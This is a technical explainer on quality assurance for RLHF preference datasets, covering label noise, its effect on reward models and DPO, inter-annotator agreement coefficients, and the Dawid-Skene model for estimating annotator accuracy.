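# Quality assurance for long-running preference datasets: agreement, consistency checks and model-assisted review

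## What a preference dataset is and how its labels go wrong

A preference dataset is a collection of judgements about which of two AI responses is better. Each record contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label naming the better one. Annotators, most of them paid contractors, supply the labels. Companies use the labels to train language models, a practice known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to test whether a new model is better than its predecessor. They use comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, but most people can pick the better of two attempts.

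Some labels are wrong, and a wrong label trains a model to favour the worse response. Quality assurance for preference data means estimating how many labels are wrong, finding them, and noticing when the error rate changes. This is harder than in most labelling work because there is usually no answer key. Collection can also run for months or years, during which the annotators, their instructions and the models that write the responses all change.

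### From prompt to training

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed a paid annotator a prompt asking why people call Lucifer the "morning star", along with two responses. One explained, with some hedging, that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people came to associate it with the devil. The other described Lucifer as simply a planet, the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator chose the first. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write such a record as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and Z is 1 if the annotator prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise.

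To learn from many such records, developers need an assumption about how labels arise. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score and makes the probability that A beats B the logistic function of the score difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. So under this model, some labels will go to the lower-scoring response, most often when the scores are close.

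A reward model learns to score responses by minimising −log σ(reward gap), where σ is the logistic function and the reward gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model, without a separate reward model. It scores a response as β·log(p/p₀), where p is the probability the language model gives the response, p₀ is the probability a frozen reference copy gives it, and β is a constant.

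This loss is sensitive to bad labels. Its slope is σ(gap) − 1, so a comparison whose label agrees with the model by a gap of 2 gets a weight of 0.12 in training, while one whose label contradicts the model by the same gap gets a weight of 0.88. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that mislabelled comparisons are often among those that contradict the model, which have the most influence on training.

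### How collection runs

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes how laboratories usually buy preference data. A laboratory signs a contract with a data vendor, and the two agree on instructions, often a long document of priorities and corner cases. The vendor's annotators then deliver labels in weekly batches. A small contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The responses come from the laboratory's own current models, because preferences between a model's own outputs train it better than preferences between another model's outputs.

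*Llama 2* (2023) gives one of the fullest accounts of a longer collection effort. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch held 5,561 and the last 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and the existing ones worked faster with practice. Nearly two thirds of the comparisons come from the last five batches, so an average over the whole dataset mostly describes the later, larger workforce. The examples also got longer, from an average of 547 tokens (word fragments) in the first batch to 1,008 in the last.

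Each time Meta trained a better chat model, it used that model to write the next responses, because a reward model is less accurate on outputs unlike those it has seen. As a result, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers, and the share of pairs they marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose steeply. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the human label on 54.7% of such pairs, which is close to chance, compared with 80.7% of pairs where the annotator had marked one response "significantly better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for its next generation of models, Meta ran six rounds, drew the two responses from two different models, and dropped the pairs that annotators had rated as similar. Dropping those pairs keeps the least certain labels out of training, but Meta still has to pay for them.

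Labelling instructions can also change during a project. OpenAI revised its instructions throughout the InstructGPT project. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A helpful but false answer could therefore be preferred under one rule but not the other, with no annotator at fault. In a later OpenAI project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), contractors received instructions over Slack and worked through three rounds of collection, each with its own interface, and every interface went through several versions. Staff turnover adds to the problem, because newcomers read only the current instructions while veterans may still follow habits formed under an older version. This kind of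 change in how people label, as distinct from what they are labelling, is called drift.

### Four reasons for an unexpected label

Suppose the dataset records a win for the other Lucifer response, the one about the planet. The annotator may have been tired and clicked without reading. Or they may have read both responses carefully but known too little to notice the factual errors. The question may have been ambiguous because the instructions never specified whether a short, confident answer should beat a longer, hedged one. Or the annotator may understand the subject well and prefer short answers.

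Annotators may disagree because of inattention, lack of expertise, an ambiguous question or a real difference of taste. These causes look the same in the recorded labels but call for different responses. Better pay or closer monitoring may fix inattention, and a specialist can replace an annotator who lacks the knowledge. An ambiguous question calls for better instructions, because relabelling under the old ones will reproduce the disagreement. A difference of taste needs no correction, and a project that deletes such labels trains its model to treat the majority's taste as everyone's.

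A simple model from Liu and colleagues shows how inattention and sincere disagreement can produce the same label. An annotator either attends to a comparison and answers as a random member of the population would, or doesn't attend and flips a coin. If 90% of people prefer A and the annotator attends 80% of the time, the annotator chooses B in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 18% of cases. Sincere minority judgements account for 8 of those 18 percentage points, so a check that treats every vote for B as an error would be wrong about almost half of them.

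An annotator's written justification is poor evidence that a label reflects a considered view. In Wu's experiment, 50 participants chose between pairs of responses and then had to justify their choices, but on 200 trials the page displayed the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants did not notice the swap in 91% of these trials. The annotator in the Lucifer case, for example, praised the planet response as specific and accurate. The experiment partly tested memory, because the page did not show the two responses side by side, and many participants may have had only a weak preference to begin with, but they still justified choices they had not made.

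### Why there is no answer key

Liu and colleagues point out that annotators may legitimately prefer different responses, so most preference comparisons have no true label. Managers can therefore seldom test annotators with known answers, as they can in image labelling by including a photograph that certainly shows a cat. A company also cannot judge one annotator by how well the finished model performs, since that result arrives late and reflects everyone's work. Fact-checking is of limited help because, as Lambert notes, the chosen response is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

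Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard practice of sending every annotator a set of "golden" labels that are treated as the truth. But Anthropic's models changed so often that comparisons were "a moving target", and the quality metrics its researchers computed agreed poorly with their own spot-checks.

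There is also a mathematical limit on how well anyone can tell a correct label from a reversed one when each comparison has only one label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives the lowest possible error rate as 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)), assuming that the true score difference d is known exactly and that correct and reversed labels are equally likely. The rate is 5% for a clear pair with d = 3, but 38% for d = 0.5, which is not much better than guessing. Identifying every reversed label among n comparisons requires differences of the order of log n, or about 14 for a dataset the size of Meta's, and real response pairs are nowhere near that far apart. Doubtful labels on close pairs therefore need a second opinion, because further analysis of the first label cannot replace it.

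### What wrong labels do to a trained model

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made the first systematic measurement of how wrong preference labels affect language models. To get labels they could treat as correct, they trained a large reward model on human preferences and used its labels. They then reversed between 5% and 50% of those labels and trained a small language model on the result with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and holding a helpful dialogue. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat that of the same model before preference training.

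The results were similar on both tasks. Each additional 10 points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information. It made little difference whether the errors fell at random or mostly on close pairs. This explains how developers could train good models on datasets in which, by the estimates Gao and colleagues collected, 20% to 40% of labels were wrong.

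Newer experiments with stronger models show steady losses. Wang and colleagues flipped labels in human-made datasets for the same two kinds of task and had GPT-5 compare the results with those of the model before preference training.

| DPO win rate (%), Wang and colleagues | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
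| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

The original labels already contain errors, so the first column is not an error-free baseline. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in Anthropic's public dataset at 39%. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% at random would bring the total to 35%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%. Flipping labels also made the reward models worse. With 40% of the dialogue labels flipped, the response that the Qwen reward model picked as the best of 20 beat an ordinary, unselected response only 43.9% of the time.

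Even a modest error rate did visible harm when Luo and colleagues used a stricter opponent, a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. A 50% win rate against this opponent means no loss. The win rate fell to 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

A label's direction (which response is better) matters far more than its strength (how much better). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on data in which annotators also rated how much better the chosen response was. Moving every rating up or down by one step gave an accuracy of 0.846 on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy to 0.804, and replacing half lowered it to 0.757. Random labels often match the original direction by chance, so replacing a quarter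 of the labels reversed only about 11% of them.

A developer may not notice the damage from random label errors. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability 0.95, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.94. If 20% of labels flip at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the recorded comparisons, and the learned difference shrinks to 1.21, though A still ranks higher. Wu observed this effect in reward models trained on Anthropic's data. The average reward gap halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a small model, and when 33% were swapped for a larger one. Yet accuracy, the figure developers usually watch, fell by only 0.9 points at 10% corruption.

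Wu also found that errors do more damage on close pairs than on clear ones. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This seems to conflict with the finding of Gao and colleagues that the type of noise hardly matters, but the designs differ. Wu reversed every label on the closest pairs, whereas an annotator who guesses gets half of them right. If the result also holds for milder errors, it is a problem for long projects, because their pairs grow closer with every new model.

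Some researchers leave the labels unchanged and modify the training loss instead. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, two methods that discount suspicious labels kept the win rate between 53% and 55% at every flip rate, higher than DPO achieved on unflipped data. Simpler corrections are less dependable. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports moderate resilience for cDPO, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, but Luo and colleagues found it worse than plain DPO. The flips in their language-model experiment were also random, whereas errors caused by tired annotators or badly worded instructions are unlikely to be. A robust loss also doesn't help when the labels are used to evaluate models.

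### Human labels in 2026

Two methods now replace some human preference labels. In AI feedback, a language model called an LLM judge is prompted to compare the responses and supplies the label. With automatically checked rewards, a program verifies a mathematical answer or runs a test on code, so no preference is needed. Preferences are still used for questions without a right answer. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder. Professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, according to Lambert, but the balance between human and AI labels in the latest ones is not public. As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how they were collected. Most measurements of label quality therefore use a few public datasets, some several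 years old.

Both substitutes for human labels, automatically checked rewards and AI feedback, can also be wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no safe level of error for automatically checked rewards, with measurable losses when 20% to 30% of annotations are wrong. For AI feedback, Gao and colleagues cite error rates of 15% to 34% on one set of questions, compared with 19% to 37% for human crowd workers. The AI judges were 2023 models, and current ones may do better, but testing this on questions of taste requires human labels that somebody has checked.

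## Measuring agreement between annotators

A project without an answer key can still compare its annotators with one another. The manager gives some comparisons, called overlap items, to two or more annotators, who label them without seeing each other's answers. The manager then counts how often the labels match. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a typical arrangement from an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, in which between 10% and 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool and most other comparisons received a single label.

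The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which is the share of overlap items that two annotators labeled the same way. With three or more annotators, it is the average rate over all pairs.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people flipping coins would agree on half of all comparisons, so an agreement rate of 73% means less than it seems to. A chance-corrected coefficient rescales the rate so that 0 stands for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

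coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The common coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa (1960) is for two annotators who label the same items. Its estimate assumes that each annotator picks each label as often as they actually did, such as the first response 55% of the time, but chooses independently of the other annotator on each item. Suppose two annotators label 100 overlap items as follows.

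| | Y picks first response | Y picks second response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X picks first response | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| X picks second response | 15 | 33 | 48 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 73 of the 100 items: both pick the first response on 40 and the second on 33. By chance, both would pick the first with probability 0.52 × 0.55 = 0.286 and the second with probability 0.48 × 0.45 = 0.216, so the expected chance agreement is 0.502. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.46.

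### Two responses in random order

Chance agreement came out close to 0.5 because most labelling software shuffles the two responses. An annotator who judges only the text will then pick the first response half the time. If the other annotator picks the first response with probability f, chance agreement is 0.5f + 0.5(1 − f) = 0.5, whatever f is. So if there are no ties and at least one annotator has no habit of favouring a position, the formula reduces to

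kappa = (agreement rate − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × agreement rate − 1

When chance agreement is 50%, an agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, 80% to 0.60, and 90% to 0.80. Kappa then adds no information beyond the agreement rate.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, which the formula converts to 0.428, the same chance-corrected figure the paper reports. A moderate tendency to favor the first or second response barely changes chance agreement. In Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the second response won 41.6% of comparisons, the first won 36.5%, and the rest were ties. If both annotators leaned that much toward the second response, chance agreement would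 rise only from 0.5 to 0.502.

### More annotators, missing labels, ties and grades

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators, who need not be the same people on every comparison. If n annotators label a comparison and n_j of them choose option j, the agreement on that comparison is

P = Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For each overlap item, P is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same option. If three annotators split two to one, P is 1/3. Observed agreement is the average of P over all overlap items, and chance agreement is Σ p_j², where p_j is the share of all labels that went to option j. Every overlap item needs the same number of labels.

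Krippendorff's alpha has no such requirement. Its formula uses disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two labels on the same comparison, and expected disagreement is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole pool. For plain choices, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For grades, it can be the squared difference. Alpha excludes comparisons with only one label, but the rest can have different numbers of labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything. The two measures actually differ, though usually only very slightly, because alpha pools the annotators' label frequencies while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate.

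Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa with a different estimate of chance. For k options, *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives it as

chance agreement = Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / (k − 1)

On the 100 items above, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, alpha and AC1 all round to 0.46. The choice between them matters only when the data are less tidy.

| Measure | Annotators | Unequal numbers of labels | Graded scales |
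|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Two, or an average over pairs | Yes, if averaged over pairs | Only by ignoring the grade |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | No | In its weighted form |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | As the variant AC2 |

All of these coefficients can treat a tie as a third label, but this lowers chance agreement. If annotators call a tie 20% of the time and split the rest evenly, chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.36, and an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.58 instead of 0.46. Annotators also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, annotators called ties on between zero and 25.7% of items, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. An annotator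 who never calls a tie can agree with one who calls ties 25.7% of the time on at most 74.3% of items, however similar their tastes. The agreement rate is therefore worth reporting twice, once with ties as a label and once without the tied items.

For graded labels from two annotators, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ w·O / Σ w·E

Here O is the observed share of each combination of grades, E is the share expected by chance, and w is a penalty, usually the squared difference between the grades. On a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better), a disagreement between −3 and 3 has a penalty of 36, and one between 2 and 3 has a penalty of 1. Disagreements between 1 and 3 and between −1 and 1 both have a penalty of 4, even though the annotators disagree about which response is better only in the second case. Reward models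 depend much more on a label's direction than on its strength, so a project with graded labels should also measure agreement on direction alone.

### Skewed labels

Showing responses in random order balances the labels only if the labels record screen position. People who run evaluations usually want to know which model won, and one model may win nearly every time. Suppose two annotators compare a new model with an old one on 100 prompts. Both prefer the new model on 86 prompts and the old one on 2. On the other 12 they disagree, and each annotator picks the new model on six of them. The agreement rate is 88%. Each annotator picks the new model 92 times, so chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853 and Cohen's kappa is only 0.18. If the analyst codes the same choices by screen position, chance agreement is about 0.5 and kappa is 0.76.

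Both figures are correct. A kappa of 0.76 means that the annotators agreed far more often than two people flipping coins would. The baseline for the 0.18 is two people who pick the new model 92% of the time without reading the responses. It is low because the annotators agreed on only two of the 14 prompts where at least one of them preferred the old model.

With more extreme skew, kappa can fall to zero or below. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it remembers about a user's preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test cases. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, which gave 99.5% agreement and a kappa of 0. On another check they agreed on 97.75% of items, but the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator used each label, was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. The labels contained too few exceptions to show whether the annotators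 agreed on them.

A high agreement rate can also be misleading. *CompOrca* (2026) had a language model read a set of training examples five times and flag noncompliant responses. Any two readings agreed on about 98% of examples, but each flagged only about 3% of them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.677. Despite the 98% agreement, more than half of the examples flagged in any one reading were not flagged consistently across all five.

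AC1 stays high on skewed labels, and is 0.86 in the example with two models. With two options, Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of labels going to one option, while AC1 estimates it as 2p(1 − p). These estimates add up to 1, so as labels become more one-sided, kappa's rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's estimate never exceeds 0.5.

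Statisticians disagree about whether this is an improvement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. It also cites Vach and Gerke, who argue that AC1 uses a different model of chance and so cannot simply replace kappa. The two-model example supports their objection, since AC1 was 0.86 even though the annotators seldom agreed on when the old model was better. Readers can see that disagreement if the four counts are printed.

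Graded scales have the same problem when most ratings fall in a narrow range. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators rated model outputs on several qualities, with an average alpha of 0.157 and an average AC2 of 0.764. For the coherence of the justification, alpha was −0.043 even though 92% of paired ratings were within one point of each other.

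### How much agreement to expect

Careful annotators will not always agree, because people have different preferences. Suppose a fraction p of careful people prefer response A. Two of them chosen at random both pick A with probability p² and both pick B with probability (1 − p)², so the highest agreement rate that anyone can expect on this comparison is

p² + (1 − p)²

The corresponding kappa, with responses in random order, is (2p − 1)².

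| Share of careful people who prefer A | Expected agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Two careful annotators will agree only 58% of the time on a comparison where 70% of people prefer the same response, which is a clear preference by most standards. The highest agreement to expect over a whole dataset is the average of these rates across its comparisons. For example, if half the comparisons have a 95% majority and half have a 60% majority, perfectly careful annotators will agree 71% of the time.

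Fixed cut-offs are misleading for preference data. In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed a scale that calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect", but they gave no evidence for the boundaries. Similar rules still appear in teaching material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. If the majority were the same size in every comparison, a kappa of 0.8 would require about 95% of careful people to prefer the same response. A manager who insisted on that value could reach it by removing all the close pairs, or by telling annotators always to pick the longer answer. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values, so the bands are even less suitable for AC1.

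A low agreement rate can also result from either carelessness or differences of taste, and other evidence is needed to tell which. Under the attention model of Liu and colleagues, the inattentive annotator in the earlier example chose the popular response 82% of the time instead of 90%. Two such annotators agree on 70% of comparisons, while two attentive ones agree on 82%. But two attentive annotators would also agree on 70% if the popular response had only an 82% majority to begin with.

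Agreement among people known to be careful on the same kind of comparison is a better benchmark than a fixed cut-off. In OpenAI's summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time on summaries from one model, while annotators agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time. Both groups would look poor against a cut-off of 0.8, but the annotators did as well as could be expected given how often the researchers agreed with each other.

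Human agreement is sometimes taken as the limit on a model's accuracy too. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels, and argue that their own model, at 65.68%, is close to it. James cites a warning against reading agreement figures this way, and arithmetic supports the warning. Each label in Lv and colleagues' dataset is the majority vote of three experts. If about 83% of experts preferred the same report in every pair, two experts would agree 71% of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular report would match 92% of the majority votes. If experts were unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, two experts would also agree 71% of the time, but no model could match more than about 71% of the votes. The limit lies somewhere between 71% and 92%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

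### How many overlap items to collect

An agreement rate from a sample has a margin of error. For two annotators per item, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

where a is the agreement rate and n the number of overlap items. With responses in random order, the margin on kappa is twice as large.

| Overlap items | Margin on an agreement rate of 73% | Margin on a kappa of 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
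| 30 | ±16 points | ±0.32 |
| 100 | ±8.7 points | ±0.17 |
| 300 | ±5.0 points | ±0.10 |
| 850 | ±3.0 points | ±0.06 |
| 1,900 | ±2.0 points | ±0.04 |

About 300 overlap items give a rough estimate of a batch's agreement rate, and 850 give a reasonably precise one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 73% to 68% between two batches, a manager needs about 1,300 overlap items in each. Thirty items per annotator are far too few to rank individuals.

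Published checks are often small. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models on legal questions, reports agreement of around 80% from a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs. That is about 67 pairs, so the margin of error is nearly 10 points and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 71% or as high as 89%. Sample-size tables from medicine can also give too low a number, because they are often designed for hypothesis tests rather than for estimating agreement. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* used such a table to choose a sample of 59 cases, enough to test with 90% power whether kappa differs from 0.5. A sample that small is enough only if the true kappa is well away from 0.5. If 59 items were used to estimate an agreement rate near 73%, the margin of error would be 11 points.

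The number of comparisons that need a second label to measure agreement hardly depends on the size of the batch. For Llama 2, 850 such comparisons would have been 15% of Meta's first batch but only 0.3% of its last. They should be chosen at random, because if a manager sends only doubtful comparisons for a second label, the result won't represent agreement across the whole batch.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If one pair of annotators labels most of them, or if many share a prompt, the real margin is wider. Bootstrapping can allow for this. The analyst redraws the overlap items at random with replacement and recomputes the coefficient, repeats this about a thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. When items share a prompt or an annotator, the analyst should redraw whole groups instead of single items. Lv and colleagues used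 a bootstrap to put their kappa between 0.412 and 0.444.

### Published figures

The earliest study in the table below is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which annotators picked the best of four texts. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking for an overall preference with asking about helpfulness and safety separately. In *TaP* (2025), Jin, Shen and colleagues had three PhD students and six LLMs label the same 300 pairs of Chinese responses.

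| Source | Task | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Best of four texts | 38% and 46% between annotators on two tasks; about 60% between authors |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two summaries, indifferent answers left out | 72% between annotators |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Ranking 4 to 9 responses | 72.6 ± 1.5% between training annotators; 77.3 ± 1.3% in a separate group |
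| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Two replies in a live chat | About 63% between annotators and researchers |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two responses | 61.65% overall; 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Two responses, six grades | Weighted kappa 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
| Jin and colleagues, TaP | Two responses or a tie | 76.7% to 80.0% between humans; 89.6% to 96.0% between LLMs |
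| Lv and colleagues | Two research reports | 71.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Two answers to a legal question | About 80% |

The agreement rates in the last column aren't comparable enough to rank these projects. The 2019 study offered four options, so chance agreement is 25%, and the 60% agreement between authors gives a kappa of 0.47, about the same as 73% agreement on a choice between two. The summarisation project left out indifferent answers, which removes many of the hardest cases. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement between annotators and researchers, who may have had different standards, and it comes from about 320 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

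Agreement depends as much on the difficulty of the task as on the annotators. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other, but those labels were not independent. Lv and colleagues found that agreement between experts ranged from 0.503 on law and regulation to 0.348 on the arts.

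Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was 5 to 7 points higher when annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately. With a single overall question, each annotator has to weigh safety against helpfulness, and people who agree on each may still weigh them differently.

"Agreement" can be defined in more than one way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines raw agreement as the share of items on which all annotators agree. By that definition, Lv and colleagues' experts scored 57.8% rather than 71.4%. Three annotators choosing by coin flip would all agree 25% of the time.

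Higher agreement also does not show that a group of annotators was better chosen. OpenAI screened the annotators who produced its InstructGPT training data but not the separate group it hired for comparison, and the unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often.

HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much filtering can raise an agreement coefficient. Three to five annotators graded each pair of responses from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were more than two points apart. This raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. They then removed pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, 22% of the sample, which raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. They interpret the final figure as good reliability.

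But choosing the most similar labels raises agreement even if the labels are worthless. If five people flip coins between two options, at least three must land on the same side, so keeping the three most similar labels would always produce perfect agreement. The figure that describes the annotators' agreement is 0.489. What to do with contested comparisons is a separate decision. The filtered data may still be better for training, although OpenAI's attempts to filter its summarisation data generally made its reward models less accurate, and leaving out annotators with poor agreement did not help.

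In the TaP study, LLMs agreed with each other more than the students did. All 15 pairs of LLMs matched on at least 89.6% of labels, while the three pairs of students matched on 76.7% to 80.0%. Two of the three students agreed more with every LLM than with either other student. Part of the gap comes from the procedure. Each student chose A, B or a tie once, whereas an LLM's label came from its scores on four qualities, averaged over both orders of the responses. Averaging removes random variation that remains in a single choice. LLMs may also share errors, in which case their high agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

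## Telling mistakes from real differences of opinion

One prompt in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response is a 356-word discussion of factors to consider, and the second is a 53-word explanation that it depends on the person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this pair in *Diverging Preferences* to illustrate disagreement about length. Every MultiPref comparison has labels from four annotators. Suppose two prefer the long response and two prefer the short one.

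As with the Lucifer pair, the split may come from carelessness or from a difference of taste. The prompt may also be ambiguous about whether the user wants a decision or help making one. Or the annotators may see the same strengths in both responses but take "helpful" to mean different things, such as complete or quick to use. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. Four annotators choosing at random would split two against two 38% of the time.

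*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from slips or unclear guidelines, and as signal when the task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Most preference tasks produce both kinds, so it is hard to tell which kind a particular disagreement is.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting gives every annotator the same weight, even if some are much better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate without knowing the true answers. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. The method has four steps:

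1. Guess the true label of each comparison, for example from the share of votes for each response.
2. Treat these guesses as an answer key and estimate how often each annotator is right.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas. Step 3 is Bayes' rule:

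P(true label is k) ∝ π(k) × the product over annotators m of θₘ(vote | k)

Here π(k) is the share of comparisons whose true label is k, and θₘ(j | k) is the probability that annotator m votes j when the truth is k. Step 2 estimates the second quantity from the current probabilities:

θₘ(j | k) = Σ P(k) where m voted j / Σ P(k) over everything m labelled

Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and vote A, B and B. Before the votes, both labels are equally likely. The first vote multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each vote for B divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds for A are therefore 9/2.25, or 4 to 1, so the model assigns A a probability of 80% even though the majority voted B. Six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 would have to vote B to outvote the first one.

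The accuracies come from how often each pair of annotators agrees. The best annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the other two agree with each other only 52% of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1, as in the formula for kappa, gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If errors are independent, each figure is the product of two annotators' values of 2 × accuracy − 1. For the best annotator that value is √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, which means an accuracy of 0.9.

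This calculation needs many overlap items. With 300 per pair of annotators, the margin of error on the 0.04 is about ±0.11, so the estimate of 0.9 would be almost useless. More accurate annotators, or a larger pool of them, make the estimates more stable. The calculation also assumes that most annotators do better than chance, because accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates.

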